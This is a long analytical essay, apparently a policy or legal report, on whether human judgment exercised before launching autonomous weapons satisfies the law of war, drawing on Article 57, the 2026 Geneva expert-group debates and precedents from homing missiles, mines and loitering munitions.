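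Commanders already act on written rules, such as rules of engagement, though, and few people think this makes their decisions empty. Armies also drill soldiers to shoot, move and communicate without stopping to think. A former US Army intelligence specialist told Saxon that armies want this automatic behaviour in the technical parts of fighting, but expect soldiers to reason from what they know of their surroundings when the situation changes. A written rule normally limits a person who can still notice that a case is odd and hold fire, but in an autonomous weapon the rule replaces that person for the length of the mission. The philosophers' argument therefore counts only against rules that operate with nobody left to see the exceptions.

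Some decisions need little of this noticing. A ship's crew can set its guns to fire at anything approaching at missile speed, and that rule has few exceptions, at least on the open sea. Even if people cannot codify moral judgment as a whole, they could still codify that small part of it well enough.

Philosophical Disquisitions raises a different objection, to the first premise. With machine learning, engineers don't have to write out moral principles, because a system can infer its own from many sample cases. This may help someone who thinks machines could one day judge for themselves, but not someone who relies on people's judgment in advance. No person wrote or weighed the principles the system inferred, and perhaps no person can read them.

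It also uses invented figures to compare a soldier who judges well but picks morally inappropriate targets 20% of the time with a machine that has no moral judgment and does so 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues concede that machines may make fewer errors of fact and timing, but argue that a machine still would not act for the right reasons. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, likewise argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of warfare better than people do.

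This is the only argument here that could rule out advance judgment in principle, and only for someone who believes that each act of killing must rest on a person's moral reasons at the time. That premise is close to the argument from human dignity, and it is much weaker when the target is an incoming missile. Even Purves and colleagues do not call for an absolute ban. They think the reason against these weapons is strong, but that a large enough fall in mistakes, for example, could outweigh it.

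### When each safeguard becomes an excuse for the other

Limits set in advance and approval of each target are supposed to back each other up. But officials may accept loose limits because an operator will check each target, and the operator may check lightly because officials have already tested and approved the system. Critics of Israel's approvals in Gaza say operators there checked lightly for this reason.

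Both halves have a basis in American policy. The policy does not require senior review for weapons with no autonomous mode, whose operators select the targets. Yet officials could defend hasty approvals by pointing to the judgment of planners and designers. Saxon's example is the US Navy's LOCUST project, a swarm of small drones that share information and attack together. Naval officials promised there would "always be a human monitoring the mission". But Saxon expects that as swarms grow larger and faster, keeping human reasoning in their operation will become impossible or nearly impossible.

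The two levels can fail together. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. The reviewers accept this error rate because they expect operators to catch 90 of the mistakes, leaving 10 wrong strikes. But the operators know the system passed its tests, so they look briefly and catch only 20. The result is 80 wrong strikes, eight times what the reviewers expected.

Some Geneva delegates have tried to address half of the problem through the 2024 draft, which also classed as autonomous any weapon that needs "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 welcomed this as a way to close a loophole, since a government could otherwise add a button and declare that a person had decided. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, the group also asks states to treat automation bias, which can make approvals nominal, separately from bias in a system's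 data.

Relying on two imperfect checks is still sensible. In the example, the careless operators prevented 20 wrong strikes that tests alone would have let through. The mistake was setting the limits according to what operators were supposed to catch. Testers could instead plant known errors among the proposals, measure how many the operators catch under realistic pressure, and base the limits on that figure. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* suggests that the figure might be low. It questions whether a release decision means much when the person is 4,000 miles from the weapon, and finds that monitoring a weapon until impact invites human error. Anyone who accepts this should want stricter limits in advance. The two levels' reliance on each other is therefore a reason to set a separate minimum for each, not an argument against advance judgment.

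Limits can also loosen with use. Human Rights Watch recalls that defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, often said armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert. States that owned them then repeatedly used them in cities and towns. Bode and Huelss study how the use of autonomous weapons may change what people consider an appropriate use of force. If so, a standard of "appropriate" judgment could weaken without anyone rewriting it, because hurried approvals would come to seem normal.

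### What would a minimum contain?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in the use of lethal force. The group considers the spread of modern AI to many more kinds of operation a more urgent problem than autonomy itself. But it is difficult to decide how much human involvement the law should require.

Noel Sharkey proposed that a commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area, be able to react to any change since planning, take an active mental part in the attack, have time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly. Saxon objects that no rule of war requires full awareness, which commanders almost never have. Requiring active participation would also rule out fast missile defences such as Phalanx, which navies have used for decades. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre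 ask only for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and proper testing and training. Saxon finds this too vague because it doesn't specify how much an operator must know for a decision to be "informed".

Saxon would rather change the weapons. Under "coactive design", engineers make people and machines depend on each other, and keep the weapon slow enough for people to apply reason and law while it operates. People would make the decisions that involve complex or conflicting values. Saxon admits that military buyers mainly want speed, so coactive design would probably require a rule that also binds rival armies.

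Article 36 makes a more modest proposal that would be easier to check. It wants users to understand the weapon adequately, including what will trigger it and what effects it may have where they intend to use it. Before the launch against the tanks, a superior could ask the commander which civilian vehicles resemble the target profile, whether any are likely to be in the valley, and what the drones will do if the tanks drive into a village. If the commander could not answer, the approval would be only nominal, however well the engineers had done their work.

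## Does the law of war require a new judgment for each attack?

A commander who can explain what the drones may do in the valley has judged the operation once, before launch. Whether the law requires more depends mostly on the duty to take precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, but the ICRC regards the article's main duties as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. American officials accept that attackers must take feasible precautions. The dispute is mainly about when a person has to perform these duties.

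### Who must do what under Article 57

The most detailed duties apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The protocol does not specify their rank. When Switzerland ratified the protocol in 1982, it declared that the duties applied only to commanders at battalion level and above, but it withdrew this reservation in 2005.

In the tank example, the commander who approves the launch decides upon an attack, and the officer who sets the area and time limit helps to plan it. The engineer who trained the software years earlier did neither, because there was no attack to plan. The engineer's work affects what a commander can reasonably expect from the drones, but it is hard to read Article 57 as allowing the engineer's judgment to replace the commander's. The protocol deals with new weapons separately. Article 36, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires states to review a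 weapon's legality when they develop or acquire it, but passing that review does not make any particular attack lawful.

People who plan or decide on an attack must first do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives and don't have special protection, as hospitals do. They must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, as far as feasible. If they expect excessive civilian harm, they must not launch the attack. When Britain joined the protocol, it defined "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. An officer with ten minutes and a live video feed must therefore check more than an officer with ten seconds and a radar track.

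Forces must then cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it fails one of these tests. The article does not specify who must do this. Britain understands the duty to cover only those with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. On that reading, a commander who has lost the radio link to the drones has no duty to stop them. This seems to give armies an incentive to use weapons that nobody can recall. The earlier duty to choose weapons carefully partly addresses this problem. If the commander could have used drones with a more reliable link, and this would have reduced the danger to civilians, that duty required the commander to consider doing so before launch.

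The words "becomes apparent" also raise the problem of who must notice the danger. A drone's camera may record a bus beside a tank without anyone seeing the picture. The danger must become apparent to a person, because software has no legal duties. Either someone must be watching, or people must have programmed the drone to break off when it detects something like a bus.

Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Operations include more than attacks, so this duty begins before a commander approves a strike and continues afterwards. The article does not prescribe a method. A commander can take care by watching a video feed, or perhaps by setting limits so narrow that little of importance can change before the weapon fires.

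### One attack or ten?

All of these duties except constant care apply to "an attack". Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, but doesn't specify where one attack ends and the next begins. Suppose a commander activates the drones once and they destroy ten tanks over the next hour. If this is one attack, the commander must verify the targets and weigh the civilian harm once, before activation, but if it is ten attacks, somebody must do so ten times.

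Armies have never counted each shot as a separate attack. A platoon that storms a hill may fire thousands of rounds, and everyone would call it a single attack. Britain, Germany and several other states also declared, on joining the protocol, that military advantage means the advantage expected from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. Both points favour treating one activation as one attack.

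Article 51, by contrast, forbids attackers to bombard a town as if it were one target when it contains several clearly separate military objectives. An air force can't flatten a whole district to destroy three ammunition depots in different parts of it. The rule is about bombarding an area and was not written for weapons that choose among targets, but it still limits how far attackers may merge targets for their own convenience, at least where civilians are concentrated.

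Suppose the commander expects one of the ten strikes to kill five civilians but cannot tell which one. If the operation counts as one attack, the expected harm is five civilian deaths for ten tanks destroyed. If it counts as ten attacks, all judged at activation, the expected harm from each is half a death for one tank. The ratio is the same, so the number of attacks counted makes little difference as long as nobody learns anything new.

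Then a bus with thirty passengers stops beside the seventh tank. If the seventh strike is a separate attack, somebody must verify the target again and weigh thirty deaths against the value of destroying one tank. If it is part of a single attack, the commander may have already done the required weighing. Forces would still have to call off the strike if the danger became apparent, but they might have no duty to make a new check that could reveal it. A lawyer could also try to justify the thirty deaths by the value of destroying all ten tanks.

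Diplomats in Geneva touched on this problem on 1 September 2026, when they discussed which weapons count as autonomous. The draft excluded cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack had chosen a specific target or group of targets. Norway gave the example of a convoy of enemy tanks on a particular road, which counts as a group because the tanks are together in space and time, according to an unofficial United Nations (2026) transcript made by speech recognition. Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not be a group, even if an operator had picked out each of them. Israel argued that once people have determined the specific targets, they have already made the critical judgment, whenever the strike occurs.

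Another United Nations transcript shows that the chair later recorded an understanding of "specific group" close to the Pentagon's, in which people must have determined the grouping themselves. On Norway's account, the tanks were a single group when the commander approved the strike, but may have stopped being one when they scattered.

The diplomats were defining a type of weapon, so none of this determines how many attacks an activation contains. But the features that unite the vehicles in Norway's convoy suggest a workable test. Several engagements can reasonably count as one attack if a single assessment of the targets and nearby civilians is likely to remain true for all of them. Ten tanks on a desert road could pass this test, but probably not if they were spread through several villages an hour later.

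### Is a judgment at activation enough?

Schmitt and Thurnher, the military lawyers with whom Saxon disagrees, gave an early and influential defence of judgment at activation in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They argue that a commander can judge beforehand whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and that people can build cautious limits on such harm into the software. In their view, if the commander acts reasonably on the information available, the attack is not unlawful merely because no person supervises each engagement.

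The protocol's wording supports this view. Its rule on excessive harm concerns the harm and advantage an attacker expects, so it does not require a perfect prediction of the result. The rule also applies to the decision to launch an attack. No article requires a person to approve each engagement separately.

Those who think human judgment at activation is not enough rely on the legal duties that continue after launch. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, considers that people may need to exercise further control while a weapon selects and attacks targets, partly to make up for shortcomings in development and at activation. The campaign group Article 36 goes further and argues that a machine should not move from one attack to the next without a person applying the law to each.

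The two views lead to nearly the same result for a missile interceptor that hits its target within seconds, because nobody could learn anything useful between activation and impact. They lead to different results when drones stay active over a town for six hours. Schmitt and Thurnher are right that the law allows judgment before the strike, but the commander's judgment was about a particular situation and becomes less reliable as that situation changes. To rely on it for all six hours, the commander must have had good reason to expect it to stay correct, or have arranged for somebody to notice if it did not.

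### From "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment"

The Geneva experts had been working since 2024 on a draft known as the rolling text, under their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. Much of the discussion in 2025 concerned the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported that 42 states said at that year's September session that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), recorded provisional agreement on some passages, but none would be final until the whole text was agreed. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was still in the draft in March 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

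The chair circulated a draft final report in July. By the last session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the wording was "human judgment and control", with a clarification that this did not mean constant direct control. The chair then proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgment".

Israel welcomed the change, saying that the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that somebody had to keep controlling the weapon while it operated. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate, Israel said that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Norway and Pakistan preferred the old order. Pakistan warned that attaching "human" only to "judgment" might lead readers to conclude that a machine could control itself. It added that judgment should come first because people must decide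 what the law requires before they can use control to achieve it. Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

A new sentence in the same paragraph caused more trouble. It allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with the law.

Israel objected that the sentence could require a human determination for each use and did not sufficiently recognize measures taken beforehand. It wanted the sentence to require only that the weapon's use comply with the law, without prescribing how people achieve that. Norway, by contrast, worried that the sentence implied a determination before activation was always enough. It accepted that this would sometimes be enough, but argued that the duty of constant care requires people to reassess when circumstances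 change.

Pakistan made the sharpest criticism of the word "provided", arguing that a state could satisfy the sentence by determining in good faith that a weapon would comply with the law, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan also distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. Bangladesh wanted the determination to be based on the circumstances of the attack as well as its anticipated effects, and warned against letting indirect control make human involvement merely remote or procedural.

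Israel's objection reveals a tension in the draft. If someone must make a determination from the effects of a particular attack, work done at the design stage cannot satisfy the requirement alone. But Article 57 contains much the same tension, since it assigns its duties to the people who plan or decide upon an attack. Israel can fairly say that good design makes compliance more likely, but it is much less clear that design can replace the assessment those people must make.

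### Air defence and control over effects

Ireland proposed another version, under which people would have to remain able to act on their judgment for as long as the weapon was operating. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant control, which would be impossible in air defence. When a threat arrives within seconds, a person is unlikely to have time to understand the situation and intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer call off the attack, though an autonomous weapon might still be able to abort it on its own.

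Norway answered that it was not asking for constant control. It said that if the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon then. This answers much of Singapore's objection, because an air-defence crew that can make no further judgment in those seconds has nothing new to apply. But it also means the air-defence example can't settle the case of drones that search for an hour, because a commander may learn a great deal in that time.

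The ICRC said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. They might do so through narrow limits set before launch, so this view leaves room for advance judgment. But because the requirement applies to a "specific attack", it again raises the question of how many attacks an operation contains. A commander may control the likely effects of an hour's operation as a whole without controlling what happens at the seventh tank.

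The chair had removed the number of engagements from the list of possible limits, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted it restored. Norway saw this limit as a practical way to require new authorization after a certain number of strikes. A state could adopt such a limit without deciding whether ten engagements are legally one attack or ten.

Britain supported the chair's general approach and linked it to Article 57. It said people judge expected effects and military advantage, then apply those judgments through measures of control. It warned that focusing too narrowly on one point in a weapon's life would miss other forms of control that help armed forces obey the law.

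The United States considered three things always necessary: a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. In response to Ireland's concern that much time could pass between a person's judgment and the strike, it also proposed adding measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene, to the extent feasible and as the law required. By recognizing that judgment before launch may need a follow-up, it made a significant concession to the critics. But "to the extent feasible" leaves open whether an army must buy and use weapons that make intervention possible.

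Belgium asked who would authorize a major change that a weapon proposed to its own mission. One draft provision allowed any person to do so, possibly including an employee of the manufacturer, but Belgium wanted it to be someone operating the system. Israel opposed requiring a person to authorize every such change, arguing that software could lawfully update itself within limits set beforehand.

### What states adopted

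The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had proposed stopping the clock so that states could finish.

The text kept the new word order. According to a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting, In den Bosch later said the text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. The text also sets out relevant measures and requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

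Just before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record its understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. It also understood one of the listed measures to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had authorized beforehand. Other states do not have to accept Turkey's reading, but its statement shows how a government could join the consensus without accepting that people must judge each engagement.

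Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that work together may change during an operation. One sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may attack. It may be impossible to determine in advance which components these will be. This makes judgment at activation harder, because a commander who does not know which components will take part may also have trouble anticipating their effects.

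Human Rights Watch welcomed the text's recognition that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but criticized states' cuts, which included references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Those who rely on advance judgment should also regret some of the deletions, because if people exercise much of their judgment during design, it matters whether a later commander can predict what the weapon will do and trace why it did it.

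The report is not a treaty, and its adoption did not start treaty negotiations. At the Review Conference that ended on 21 November 2026, states gave the expert group a mandate to prepare an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that they put off deciding whether it would be binding, and that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate for a binding treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But under the consensus rule, Israel could block a text that requires a determination for each use, and Norway could block one that treats a determination before activation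 as always sufficient.

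## What precedent do fire-and-forget weapons set?

A fire-and-forget weapon steers itself to its target after launch. With many models, nobody can redirect or recall it, so the point of no return that Finland described in Geneva comes as soon as the crew fires. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, argue that a definition of human control is impractical if it rules out weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. In their view, crews keep effective control even of a weapon they cannot recall, because they have learned how it behaves and where it is likely to fail.

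Like Saxon's point about artillery shells, this is a good argument against requiring that every weapon be stoppable until impact. Whether it also supports weapons that select their own targets depends on what the crew decided before firing.

### How a homing weapon reaches its target

One of the first homing weapons was the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe how submarine crews used it. A crew found an enemy ship, then aimed and fired as they would with any other torpedo. The Wren ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of the ship's propeller, correcting errors in the crew's aim. Crews did not send it into the open ocean to look for ships, because that would have wasted a torpedo.

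The United States first used a similar torpedo, Fido, against German submarines in May 1943, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). A radar-guided anti-ship glide bomb followed in 1945, and a heat-seeking air-to-air missile was first used in combat in 1958.

A homing missile has a seeker, a sensor that detects the target by its heat, noise or radio signals, or by sending out radar pulses and picking up the echo. Some seekers lock on before launch, so the crew knows which object the missile will follow. If the target is too far away for this, the missile must lock on after launch. It flies to a chosen point, switches on its seeker and homes in on an object that fits its settings.

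A fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft beyond visual range may never see it, even on a screen. Radar and computers supply its altitude, its speed and its response to an electronic identification signal. The pilot uses this information and the wider situation to judge whether it is an enemy and whether to attack. If the missile locks on after launch, it carries no data about that particular aircraft. The pilot must fire so that the intended aircraft is the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on.

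The pilot has therefore made a judgment about a particular aircraft by launch, and has to judge in advance only what might enter the seeker's view during the missile's flight.

Cruise missiles may fly for several hours, which leaves a much longer gap between the decision to launch and the strike, but many of them fly to a fixed location, such as a building. Planners know the building will still be there when the missile arrives. They can't know who will be walking past, so they rely on what the building is and how likely civilians are to be near it.

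### Why the Pentagon calls these weapons semi-autonomous

The Department of Defense classes fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. When the seeker switches on, there should be no other targets in its "acquisition basket", the area in which it can detect a target. CNAS points out that the user of such a weapon chooses the target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after activation.

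The label also depends on how people use the weapon, as with Anduril's Altius drone. A crew that fired the same missile along an empty bearing, hoping an enemy ship would turn up, would be using an autonomous weapon.

### The conditions behind the practice

Four conditions have usually kept the risk of hitting a wrong target low. The crew knows of a particular target or group, which gives it something specific to judge. The flight is short and the seeker searches a small area, so the crew's judgment is likely to still be correct at impact. The weapon has only one warhead, which limits the harm if the judgment is wrong by then.

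Armed forces also accepted homing weapons because unguided ones were much less accurate. Half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, according to CNAS, and commanders sent up to 1,000 bombers to make a hit likely. Later guided weapons typically miss by tens of feet or less.

The conditions depend on one another, because the area to search grows as the target moves. A ship travelling at speed *v* for time *t* can be anywhere within a circle of radius *vt*, whose area is π(*vt*)². Doubling the delay therefore quadruples the area. The table shows the result for a ship that can travel at 30 knots (nautical miles an hour). The last column assumes, for illustration, that other ships are scattered at random with an average of one per 1,000 square nautical miles.

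| Time since the sighting | Greatest distance (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Other ships in the area, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 | 79 | 0.08 |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 707 | 0.7 |
| 2 hours | 60 | 11,310 | 11 |

After two hours, the area is 144 times as large as after ten minutes. On these assumptions, the chance that at least one other ship is in the area rises from about 8% to near certainty. These are upper limits, since a crew that knows the ship's course can search a smaller area. But even a crew that judges the target accurately soon knows little about what else the missile may meet.

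The US Navy built its Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered service in the early 1980s, for this problem. The missile flew along a bearing towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it did not detect a target there, it used radar to search the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. A missile flying at 480 knots would take half an hour to reach a ship 240 nautical miles away, so it might have to search the 707 square nautical miles in the table's middle row. If the sighting was already ninety minutes old at launch, the ship could be anywhere in the area in the bottom row, and the search would cover only a sixteenth of it.

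CNAS, like Scharre and Horowitz, classes this missile among weapons that select their own targets, although its crew fired it at a particular ship. The crew's intention did little to determine which ship the missile would find, because no firing procedure could keep other ships out of such a large area. This weakens the objection a lawyer might raise, that the crew intended to hit only that ship, as the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires.

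The navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s without ever using it in combat, so its history shows that a navy was willing to field such a weapon, but not that the weapon worked safely in war. The new Maritime Strike Tomahawk restores the long-range anti-ship role, according to Army Recognition's *US Navy's USS Spruance destroyer fires new Maritime Strike Tomahawk missile*. TWZ's *Black Tomahawk Cruise Missile Seen for the First Time* explains that crews can use a two-way data link to correct the missile's course or give it a different target in flight. A crew can thus replace an old sighting with a new one, unless the enemy jams the link.

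### Two ships that nobody aimed at

Homing missiles have hit the wrong ship even on short flights. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles at a British carrier group. The British ships took countermeasures, including firing chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material. Defence minister Peter Blaker told Parliament that the missiles failed to acquire a warship and locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983). The Gazette, Britain's official journal, records that fires forced the crew to abandon ship within an hour and that twelve people died.

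The *Atlantic Conveyor* was a merchant ship, but Britain had requisitioned it to carry helicopters and military stores, so it was probably a lawful target. It is less clear whether the missiles hit the wrong target, because fewer hits count as mistakes when a crew selects a wider group. The missiles hit the wrong ship if the pilots had selected one of the aircraft carriers, but if they had selected the whole carrier group, the *Atlantic Conveyor* was arguably part of what they chose.

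On 12 December 1988, a US Navy jet fired an unarmed Harpoon missile at an old hulk during an exercise off Hawaii. The missile locked on to an Indian freighter, the *Jagvivek*, instead and killed a crewman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The navy said the freighter had entered restricted waters. But the captain said he had followed a course the navy gave him and had been told 40 minutes before the impact that he was out of danger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988).

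On either account, the pilot had a known target, and the safety of the shot depended on other people keeping ships out of the area. Whether the freighter ignored the restriction or the navy gave it bad information, the missile could not correct for the mistake.

These cases also bear on an argument that homing munitions are no precedent for autonomy. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* classes them as automatic weapons, which behave predictably because they carry out fixed functions against selected categories of targets. The mechanism may be predictable, but the result is predictable only if people also know what will be in front of the seeker. The Harpoon, for example, may have done just what it was built to do, which was to home in on a ship.

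The two accidents show that armed forces have been willing to tolerate the risk that one missile will hit one wrong ship. Working out how often homing missiles hit the wrong target would also require a count of all launches.

### Sensor-fuzed weapons and naval mines

A sensor-fuzed weapon carries many warheads instead of one. The American CBU-105 entered service in 1999, and American forces used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It is a bomb casing that glides over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle. The crew chooses the group, without anyone choosing which vehicle each warhead will hit.

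This is the closest precedent for the swarm of drones sent against the tank formation, and it supports letting software divide up targets within a group that a commander has chosen. But the CBU-105 works best over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, or 7 hectares, and it attacks within moments of arriving. After twenty minutes, tanks that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour may be anywhere within a 10-kilometre radius, an area of about 314 square kilometres, which is some 4,500 times as large. The precedent therefore covers an attack on the formation while it is still together, but not a search for tanks that have scattered.

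Naval mines go much further, since the people who lay them don't know which ship will set them off or when. States accepted this practice long ago, but under rules. The 1907 Hague Convention on contact mines forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control. Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes if they miss. States must also try to make anchored mines harmless after a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allow.

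Mines are therefore a precedent for advance authorization, and critics are wrong to claim that the law has never allowed force against a target that nobody chose. But the 1907 rules compensate for the lack of a chosen target by restricting mines and requiring warnings so that ships can keep away. Civilians can't avoid a drone that searches for targets over a town in the same way, because it doesn't stay in one place.

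The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, fell outside the wording of the 1907 rules because it did not depend on contact. Anchored in deep water, it listened for hostile submarines, ignored surface ships, and released a homing torpedo when it detected a target. CNAS considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low, since there were no civilian objects under the sea and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. The mine's surroundings provided much of the protection against mistakes that a missile crew gets from knowing its target.

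### Loitering munitions

A loitering munition flies over an area, searches for a type of target, such as radars, ships or tanks, and dives into one it finds. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares two weapons built to destroy air-defence sites. A person directs the American HARM missile towards a target, which it must find during a short flight. The Harpy stays in the air and can search for sites nobody has located.

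A radar-homing missile and a Harpy can both hit the wrong place. Horowitz told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that nobody controls a radar-homing missile after launch, even if the radar turns out to be on top of a school or hospital. He is right that armed forces already accept this danger. But a pilot who fires at a particular radar can ask beforehand what is beneath it, while someone who launches a Harpy can ask only what is usually beneath radars in that area.

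The United States has hesitated to go this far. After the 1991 Gulf War, it developed LOCAAS, a small weapon meant to find mobile missile launchers. LOCAAS could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of targets. Tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to CNAS, Pentagon leaders worried that it would attack unintended targets, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have raised the cost, and the enemy could have attacked the link.

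That search area was smaller than the area a ship can reach in ten minutes, so size alone does not explain the worry. Land usually has far more objects that a sensor can mistake for a target than open sea does. The scattered tanks might be hiding in an area about twice as large as the one LOCAAS could search.

In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz could name only one loitering munition in operation that selected its own targets, the Harpy, but that count is out of date. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, according to Just Security. Earlier, a 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link, but the manufacturer denies that the drone is fully autonomous. Such deployments show what armies are now willing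 to do, but the acceptance of homing missiles does not extend to these weapons, because homing missiles gained it under much tighter conditions.

### The last kilometre in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed drone makers towards automating the end of the flight. Pilots steer small attack drones using video from the drone's camera, and Russian jammers often cut the link as the drone nears its target. Some Ukrainian units guide drones through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed but can break. Others use drones with software that takes over the steering. Horowitz told Schneider in early 2026 that some Ukrainian weapons can now hit the target even if they lose the link in the last kilometre.

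If the pilot has already selected a vehicle, this is close to ordinary homing. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, during which a lorry travelling at 36 kilometres an hour can move at most 360 metres. The fire-and-forget precedent fits well because the drone has a known target, little time, a small area to search and one warhead.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in which small drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, is a less simple case. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but that each drone could continue without a radio signal and use its camera to identify and prioritize targets. This resembles the sensor-fuzed weapon, where people choose the group and software picks the individual target. Aircraft parked on a military airfield are also an unusually well-defined group,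 because they stay in place and have few civilian objects among them.

The precedent becomes much weaker if the drone also carries a library of permitted targets and can switch to another vehicle when it loses the one its pilot chose. Horowitz describes a further step, now feasible, in which a loitering munition flies to an area and checks one image after another until its software recognizes a Russian tank. The same camera and software could serve all of these uses, so the important difference is what engineers program the drone to do when the selected vehicle disappears behind a building. If it breaks off or crashes harmlessly, the pilot's choice still determines what it may attack, but if it looks for something similar, the pilot has authorized an attack on a vehicle that nobody has examined.

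## What limits of time, area and number keep an advance authorization valid?

A commander who authorizes attacks on vehicles that nobody has examined can still limit how long and where the weapon may search and how many times it may strike. The approval rests on assumptions about the place, such as that the vehicles in a valley belong to the enemy and that the farmers have left. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) consider it fundamental to an attack's lawfulness that such assumptions stay valid after launch.

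Some hold that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when somebody activates it. From then on, the weapon endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile, even before its sensors detect it. Others say the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If it begins at activation, whoever sets the limits of time, area and number also determines how large an attack the commander has to judge.

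### What each limit does

A time limit restricts how old the facts behind an approval can get. A lorry that carried ammunition at launch may be carrying vegetables a few hours later. Boulanin and colleagues point out that hours, days or even months can pass between activation and strike. A time limit also reduces the number of civilians the weapon encounters.

An area limit narrows down who might be present when a weapon is used. Staff can study the area before launch, look for clinics and roads, and find out when people use them. Forces can also try to keep civilians out, as air-defence crews do when they warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land, armies fenced and signposted minefields, but according to Boulanin and colleagues, these measures ultimately failed to reduce the danger to civilians. An area limit also depends on navigation, because a drone may drift out of the area if the enemy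 jams the satellite signals it uses to find its position.

A cap on the number of engagements limits total harm, provided the commander also knows roughly how much harm one strike can do. Even if the commander has completely misjudged the area, a weapon capped at three engagements can't carry out a fourth.

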